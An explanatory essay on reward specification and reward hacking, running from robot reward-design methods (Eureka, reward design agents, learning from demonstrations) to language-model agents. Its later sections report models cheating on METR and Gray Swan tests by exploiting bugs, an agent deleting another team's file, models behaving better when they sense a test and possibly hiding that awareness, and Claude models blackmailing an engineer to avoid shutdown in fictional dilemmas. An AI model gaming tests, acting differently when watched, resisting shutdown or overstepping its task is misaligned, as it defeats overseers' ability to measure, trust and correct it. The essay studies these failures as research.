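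A reward model is least reliable in situations that were rare in its training data, and an agent maximizing reward may seek out those situations. One response is to trust the model less when its estimates are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward where several value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small tests, although the "human" ratings came from three simulated annotators. Disagreement is also a poor guide if all the estimates share the same mistake. When Liu and colleagues combined several reward models on a language task, the improvement in true reward over the trusted policy was limited.

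When a robot learns from comparisons, the designer has to recognise bad behaviour when she sees it rather than anticipate loopholes. This is easier with a spilled bin than with a worn rug. Brushing the rug yields one unit of fluff every three minutes, so a one-minute clip of it shows no visible damage. An owner who compares that clip with one of the robot sitting idle will probably choose the brushing, and the reward model will learn to reward it.

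## Can a language model write the reward function instead?

The vacuum's designer forgot the cat, the plant pot and the rug. A language model might have accounted for them, because it was trained on a huge amount of text by people who care about pets, plants and furniture. It can also write code, and a reward function is usually a short program. The designer could describe the job in a few sentences and have the model write the reward function.

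### Propose, train, score, revise

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a program that does this in a loop. It gives GPT-4, then a leading language model, a description of a task and the source code of the simulator, with any existing reward function removed. The loop has four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The program trains a separate policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
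3. It scores each policy with a fitness function, a measure of success that somebody has supplied, such as the share of attempts that reach the goal.
4. It shows the language model the reward function with the best-scoring policy, along with a record of how each term's value changed during training, and asks for 16 revised versions.

A search runs for five rounds and tries up to 80 reward functions, which automates the trial and error that most human experts use. On nine of the tasks, removing the record of individual terms lowered the average normalised score by 28.6%.

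Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward functions with ones written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, using 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on 24 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the human-written rewards, which biased the comparison against Eureka. But Eureka could choose among its candidates using the same score that decided the comparison, which biased it in Eureka's favour.

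Eureka also improved human-written rewards, even poor ones, when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward function. The vacuum's designer had that problem when she wrote +1 per unit collected, but she had also forgotten the rug. We can learn little from these tests about whether a language model would remember it, because the fitness functions measured only what the benchmarks' creators had thought of.

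### The score decides which reward function survives

Suppose the vacuum's designer uses this loop with dirt collected as the fitness function. (The robot's figures are again invented.) Fifteen of the first 16 reward functions penalise spilling, and the robots trained on them clean the floor once and score 10. The other has no such penalty, so its robot spends the hour dumping dirt and collecting it again, and scores 55. The program discards the 15 reward functions that include the penalty the designer forgot, keeps the other one, and asks the language model for variations on it.

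Scoring the state of the floor at the end of the hour would fix this, since the dumping robot leaves 5 units behind. But hitting the cat still wouldn't lower the score, so a robot that cleans the cat's corner and sometimes hits the cat would score higher than one that stays away.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want, and that many tasks don't have one. As an alternative, they had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to change. They showed videos to 20 people who were new to the project, and a large majority preferred the humanoid trained with these comments to the one trained on Eureka's best original reward. It ran a little slower than the other, but its gait was safer and more stable.

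### A model that watches the robot

Somebody has to watch the robot in every round to give comments like these. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a vision-language model. The model first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions that each have a term for every subtask. After training, it looks at still images from three recorded runs of each policy, together with the values of the reward terms. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The program keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and the model uses its explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

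In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target with its hands. One early policy leaned on the package with its torso instead. The package moved towards the target, but the model gave the subtask about hands only 0.5. It then rewrote the reward for moving the package forward:

$$r_{\text{push}} = r_{\text{forward}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

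Here $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure how well each hand is placed, from 0 to 1. Taking the smaller value means the robot earns nothing for pushing with one hand. With the average, it could still earn up to half the reward.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with the human-written rewards that came with the tasks and with Eureka, which they ran with the same language model. "Success" is the benchmark's test of whether the robot reached the goal. "Alignment" measures how well the robot followed the instruction on the way there.

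| Reward function | 12 tabletop tasks: alignment | 12 tabletop tasks: success | 4 humanoid tasks: alignment | 4 humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, the new method improved the robots' behavior but not their success rate. Eureka's robot sometimes threw the package at the target, which counts as a success. In tests on two of the tasks, showing the model recorded runs raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, more than any other component did.

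The alignment scores also came from a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which evaluated videos of the finished policies. Lee and colleagues used a different model from the one that guided the search, to reduce bias. But two models can miss the same thing, especially if a video doesn't show it, and no humans checked these scores.

The method also takes a lot of computing, because every candidate reward function needs its own training run. A full search took 240 to 360 hours of graphics processor time for each humanoid task. The method can also fail when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the robot received so much reward for catching the ball that it rarely explored throwing it.

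### What people saw in the high-scoring runs

By October 2026, researchers had published many variations on this loop, each tested differently. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, put 14 of them into a common framework called BIRD and compared six, including Eureka and the Reward Design Agent. The same language model wrote all the reward functions, and every method but one could train 40 policies per search. The 21 tasks came from four suites: Meta-World (a robot arm at a table), MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies), Assistax (a robot caring for a patient) and HumanoidBench.

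The methods did about equally well. REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions instead of only the current best, was strongest overall, though the Reward Design Agent beat it on HumanoidBench. None of the others consistently outperformed the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. These were giving the language model a history of four turns, summarising the feedback it receives, scoring policies by task success, and evaluating each policy at the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward function. Two changes to the prompt, adding tips on reward design and splitting the task into subtasks, had no clear benefit. With 30 comparisons, one of the four improvements could easily be due to chance.

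The researchers combined several simple choices in a method that selected between reward functions using only a vision-language model's ratings. It came second in the overall ranking, behind a version that used the benchmarks' own rewards or success signals to select them. A model's ratings can therefore guide a search well, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

To check those standards, two people rated 257 video clips of trained robots. They scored how fully the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. Both raters co-wrote the study, but they didn't know which method had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores.

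| Suite | Tasks rated | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 5 | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 5 | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 2 | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last two suites have low correlations for different reasons. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark scored some policies too highly. Its reward for walking and crawling, which also gave the scripted hopping robot a high score, depends on posture and forward speed. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly. There were only two raters, and they generally agreed much less about naturalness than about completion. But 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on this suite were the lowest possible, so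 more raters would probably have reached the same conclusion.

On Assistax, the human raters were too generous. The robot arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place.

The most worrying policy was for scratching a patient's itch. It scored well on the main reward in the Assistax benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Assistax already had a separate score for what patients would prefer, and the policy did badly on it, but the search wasn't using that score.

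The vision-language judge was also less accurate than people at rating high-scoring policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of these policies differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. On low-scoring policies, it was about as accurate as people were. A search produces better policies as it goes on, so its judge may become less reliable just as the remaining differences get harder to see. The judge also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the result. The researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips, and then recorded the clips again from a better angle.

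### A hurt cat outside the picture

With a loop like this, the vacuum's designer no longer has to write a good reward function, but she needs a good judge of the robot's behaviour. Some faults, such as dumping dirt, are easy to judge. The Reward Design Agent's judge is given 20 images per query, or one every three minutes if they are spread over the vacuum's hour. Dumped dirt stays on the floor for several minutes before the robot collects it again, so it would appear in some of the images, and the judge could flag the fault even if nobody had mentioned spilling.

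A bump is much harder to catch. If it lasts two seconds, it has about a 1% chance of appearing in one of the images. The cat may then run out of the room, and the final image would show a clean corner. A gentle robot that left 4 units of dirt around the sleeping cat would look worse in that image.

The loop makes such a mistake more harmful because it chooses the policy that looks best. Suppose 39 of the 40 trained robots stay out of the cat's corner, and one drives into the cat but leaves the cleanest floor. If the judge misses the bump, the loop picks that robot, even if the judge was right about the other 39.

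Continuous video would show more bumps, but not one under the sofa or a tail caught beneath the brush. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving model judges measurements, such as a robot's speed, when success is hard to see. For the vacuum, these could include the pressure on its bumper and readings from a motion sensor on the cat's collar. A language model might well suggest the sensor if the designer asked how to detect an injured cat, but she would have to buy one before the judge could use its readings.

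### Robots that learn from demonstrations

All of this assumes that the robot needs a reward function, but many household robots in 2026 learn mainly from demonstrations. Their policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *HuGe* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, robots with models of this general kind can now fold clothes, set tables and make coffee.

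A leading example is the model that the company Physical Intelligence describes in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It learns to reproduce the actions in a large collection of recordings:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid o, C)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the next short sequence of actions in a recording, $o$ is what the robot has recently observed, and $C$ is the prompt, which includes the instruction. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions more likely. The formula has no reward or return, so the model doesn't search for ways to raise a score. A vacuum trained this way on recordings of people cleaning would be unlikely to dump its bin on the floor, because people don't clean that way.

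Ai and colleagues tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, on jobs such as tidying up and wiping spills. They report a high success rate in following instructions. The model could also follow instructions that contradicted its training data, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin. An owner might therefore be able to protect the cat by telling the robot to stay away from it.

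This is a strong case against worrying too much about written rewards, but people's judgments of behaviour still enter the training. The recordings include clumsy attempts and failures, so people grade them from 1 to 5 for quality and mark the mistakes. These labels become part of the prompt during training, and at home the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. If the people grading a vacuum's recordings didn't notice a tail under the brush, they would give a 5 to some runs that hurt the cat.

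Reinforcement learning also contributed indirectly, because some of the recordings came from an earlier Physical Intelligence model while it was being trained that way. The new model matched versions of the earlier one that had specialised in single tasks, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster. When Ai and colleagues trained the new model without any recordings of robots acting on their own during evaluations, it did worse on every task they compared, especially in successes per hour.

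*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier model. Its developers used reinforcement learning because a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. Their reward function is almost the same for every task. The robot loses 1 point per step until it finishes. A person labels the run a success or a failure, and a failure subtracts a further large amount, $C_{\text{fail}}$.

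A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The program uses these predictions to label actions as better or worse than expected, and the policy learns to imitate actions together with their labels. At run time, the program prompts the policy with the "better" label. With this method, one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and on some of the hardest tasks the number of successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by roughly half.

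This reward would remove the vacuum's original loophole, since dumping dirt earns nothing and takes time. But the cat's safety would depend on the person who labels the runs. Suppose a gentle robot waits for the cat to move and finishes in 14 minutes, while a rough one drives straight in and finishes in 10. If the person looks only at the floor, both runs count as successes and return −14 and −10, so training favours the rough robot. If she always notices a bump and calls it a failure, and driving straight in has a 10% chance of causing one, waiting is better whenever $C_{\text{fail}}$ is above 40, which a large constant would easily exceed.

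Other recent work on folding clothes differs in how much it relies on reinforcement learning. *DeMaVLA* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and Tongji University, describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and from people's corrections when it fails. Larchenko's *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a robot folding competition entry that placed first of 62 teams in simulation and second in the real-world final. The entry adds reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model. The network that chooses actions also predicts success and progress, and those predictions help decide which actions to reinforce. Larchenko calls the report an engineering case study and doesn't claim to know which parts were necessary.

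This work also still uses hand-written rules. *ALOE* (2026) trains a robot to fold laundry using a penalty for failure, and people had to define what counts as failure. Their list, which doesn't include tearing a sleeve, covers closing the gripper on nothing, grabbing several layers of cloth, continuing to shake the clothes, starting to fold before the garment is flat, flattening it again halfway through, hitting the table and running out of time.

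## What does the vacuum robot tell us about more capable AI?

A vacuum that wears out a rug is only a nuisance, but people who work on AI safety use such examples because they expect the same mistake to do more harm when the system is more capable and has a larger job. They argue that if a designer can't fully describe what she wants from a machine that cleans floors, she has little chance of doing so for one that plans a city. A more capable machine will also find more of the gaps in her description.

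### From a clean floor to larger goals

The full argument needs five premises:

1. Even for a simple job, people can't write down everything they care about.
2. Larger jobs affect more of what people care about, so a written goal leaves out more.
3. Training pushes an agent towards whatever scores well, even at the expense of things the score leaves out.
4. A more capable agent finds more of the harmful behaviours that score well.
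5. People won't notice and correct the errors before they cause serious damage.

The vacuum is good evidence that people leave things out of a reward function even when the job is simple. It is weaker evidence that harder jobs are harder to specify. Proving a theorem takes far more skill than vacuuming, yet a program can check a formal proof line by line. A job is hard to specify when, like city planning, it affects a lot of the world and nobody can measure the result exactly.

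The evidence only partly supports the premises about training and capability. The hackability theorems show that an incomplete reward function usually allows a harmful trade, but not that an agent will make it, and Alex Turner doubts that reward becomes an agent's goal. More capable agents did worse in the traffic simulation, where blocking the slip road raised the average speed. But Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the computer tasks in Thaman's benchmark without cheating once.

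### A cleaner that rips up the cushions

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used a house-cleaning robot to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. His robot earns reward for reducing dust, so it might throw out dusty valuables or tear open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. He agrees that a simple hand-written reward won't produce a good cleaner. He also thinks there is too little suitable data for the robot to learn by imitation, and that existing ways of learning rewards from people probably aren't good enough.

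Garfinkel's conclusion is that people won't have very capable house-cleaning robots until they solve the problem of telling robots what they want. Garfinkel finds this more natural than concluding that people will build powerful, destructive dust-minimisers unless somebody solves the problem soon. A robot that doesn't know what good cleaning is can't clean well, so progress on this problem and progress in making robots capable have to come largely together.

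He gives two reasons to expect that people will catch the mistake. A robot's goals and skills develop during the same training, so its designer would see the problem long before the robot could do anything catastrophic, and probably before it could work a door handle. Sensible people would also respond to an obviously unsuitable hand-written reward by looking for a better method, probably one that learns from people's preferences, instead of releasing the robot.

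For a catastrophe to happen anyway, methods that look promising would have to produce extremely dangerous systems, and people would have to miss serious faults in those methods until it was too late. Garfinkel doubts both. If a method tended to make systems deceptive, for example, he would expect some failed or harmless attempts at deception first. He says this early warning depends on gradual progress, with many training runs over several years producing systems of intermediate ability. A sudden jump in ability would give people less warning.

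The household robots of 2026 mostly fit his prediction. Their makers rely on demonstrations, corrections and people's judgements, because nobody has written a formula for a tidy kitchen. But his argument works best for faults that ruin the product, such as tearing up cushions, because nobody would keep a robot that did that. A robot that cleans very well but bumps the cat three or four times a year, mostly while the owner is out, might still get excellent reviews.

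### Capable agents that cheat

Coding agents, which use language models to write and run software, are harder to fit into Garfinkel's argument. Software often comes with tests that a computer can run, so a developer can train a model to pass them without first working out how to describe good programming.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

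The cheating also made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. Even the lower estimate is longer than a working day, so the model had become very capable without learning to stay within the rules.

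According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR nevertheless called it a positive sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. This is close to Garfinkel's point about early warnings. However, OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication.

Much lower rates are possible in newer models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan that covered 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is the same kind of mistake as a robot breaking a vase because it is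 in the way.

The scenarios differ from METR's, so the results don't show how much OpenAI has improved since GPT-5.6 Sol. But the low rate suggests that developers can reduce cheating when they try. The high rate shows that a company may release a capable model that still cheats in most of these scenarios, which we would not expect from Garfinkel's argument.

### Faults that look like good work

The main reply to Garfinkel is that training can remove the faults people see and leave the hidden ones, because hidden faults still get a good score.

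Suppose, using invented figures, that the vacuum can earn 4 extra points in each of 100 runs by pushing the cat aside to collect more dirt. Its owner subtracts 45 points whenever she sees this happen, and she is home for 90 of the runs. A robot that always pushes the cat gains 400 points and loses 4,050, while one that never does gains and loses nothing. A robot that pushes the cat only when she is out gains 40 points and loses none. If the robot can tell whether she is home, training favours this third policy, which looks the same to her as never pushing the cat.

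The essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* makes a similar argument about honesty. It imagines a chatbot with a component, called the critic, that learns to predict how people will score each answer. The critic could learn to favour answers that match what the chatbot believes, or answers that match what the chatbot thinks the user believes. The two rules are about equally simple, but when the user is wrong, telling her what she believes usually earns the higher score. The second rule therefore predicts the scores better, and training is more likely to produce it. The essay cautions that current language models don't have a separate critic.

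Some evidence suggests that models can behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, models will look more honest in obvious tests than they are elsewhere.

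Testers may also find it hard to tell when this is happening. Transformer reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without saying so.

But peralice found the difference in a small experiment on a model already on sale. This is the kind of early warning Garfinkel expects. The disagreement is over whether such warnings will keep coming as models improve, and whether developers will fix the cause or only what the test measures.

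### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks part of the problem is that almost all published reward functions depend on an agent's visible behaviour and its results. He calls these reward functions "behaviorist" and points out that they can't penalise lying separately from getting caught lying. He argues that a sufficiently advanced AI trained this way would learn to seem cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave. The vacuum that pushes the cat only when the owner is out is a very simple version of this.

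Byrnes thinks better reward functions must be possible because the human brain seems to have one. People can feel bad from imagining a friend finding out what they did, even if the friend never will. In his account, the brain rewards and punishes thoughts as well as events.

Byrnes gives the example of a spider. If the brain's reward system responded only to the sight of a spider, people would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem, much as the vacuum could earn a perfect score by covering its camera. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that produces the reward also learns, so it responds to the belief that a spider is nearby. He wants to know how to give an AI something similar, so that it would get a penalty for believing it had hurt someone, whether or not anybody saw.

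Nobody knows how to write that as code, and Byrnes considers it an unsolved theoretical problem. He accepts that designers will have to find some of the numbers by trial and error. But tuning a reward function with 100 adjustable numbers doesn't help if every setting produces a dangerous system. The robot arm that wiped a table had a small version of this problem.

His argument is mainly about future AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does. He extends it to language models only if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning. Humans are also only partial evidence that the solution works, since many of them cheat when they expect to get away with it. But if he is right about hidden misbehaviour, commercial pressure won't solve the problem as Garfinkel hopes, because a system that misbehaves only when nobody can tell will sell as well as an honest one.

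### Asking a language model not to cheat

The vacuum's designer had to express every correction as a number, whereas someone using a language model can tell it what not to do. Such instructions often work less well than one might expect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts, and judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

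*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a test in which a model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was 95% when the prompt included a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The model could presumably understand this request, so a better description of the task was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

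### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers can also correct a model by training it further. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this at Anthropic. Some of the company's models had behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced this largely to the training meant to make Claude 4 behave well, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas let the model use tools and act by itself. Similarly, a vacuum trained in a flat without pets won't have learned how to behave around a cat.

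They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing somebody for a crime. Sizes in the table are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
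| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain refusals made little difference, even though the roughly 10,000 examples closely resembled the test. Answers that explained the model's values worked far better. In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to help, yet these examples did as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text.

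Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

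A narrow fix can be worse than it looks because it removes a warning to the developers but leaves most of the problem unsolved. The vacuum designer's penalty for tipping over the plant pot was a fix of this kind.

The advice worked only when it was well written. The researchers had a model revise each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour in the test rose to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% without the stories needing to be about blackmail.

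These results come from one company's models and tests, and the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't expect such training to stop a model from learning to reward hack if later training encourages it. Developers still have to make sure the rewards agree with the principles.

### When the instructions run out

OpenAI also put more weight on principles when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend and subject to human oversight. The new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

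A model that uses its judgement can also misjudge what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a literal reading of instructions fails in cases nobody fully anticipated. The passage also warns against a model privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the person may have overlooked and let her decide. A vacuum that worked this way might tell its owner that the cat was asleep in the corner and ask whether to leave the dirt until later.

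Mowshowitz thinks the revision changes less than it seems. He still sees a set of rules for action, rather than the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. He regrets that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects to a level that users can override. But under a new rule that users can't override, the model must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This addresses the concern that a model might behave differently when nothing seems to be at stake.

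Writing a principle down doesn't make a model follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The company is testing new training methods to teach its models the values.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then use some mixture of example answers, learned reward models and tasks that a program can check. No single hand-written formula defines the reward, as +1 per unit of dirt does for the vacuum robot. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model has been trained on a great deal of text about cats, rugs and what people think of those who harm them. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that starting from human reasoning probably contributes a lot to current models being mostly nice, but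 may matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

Reasons could help Claude, probably because a language model can connect an explanation about one case with what it knows about others. A bump penalty of 45 carries no information about why the cat matters, so the robot vacuum learns nothing from it about the rug or a closed bedroom door. Arguments that apply the vacuum example directly to language models tend to miss this difference.

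The comparison holds better for reinforcement learning, where a test suite or a reward model is only a proxy for what the developers want. MIRI describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, which spread the behavior.

Such a fault is harder to find than the vacuum's. Anyone can read the vacuum's rule and work out that it rewards dumping, but a learned reward model contains no line of code about goblins. People could at least see the goblins in the answers. If a reward model gave slightly higher scores to overconfident answers, the fault would be much harder to notice, especially if the people checking it also preferred those answers.
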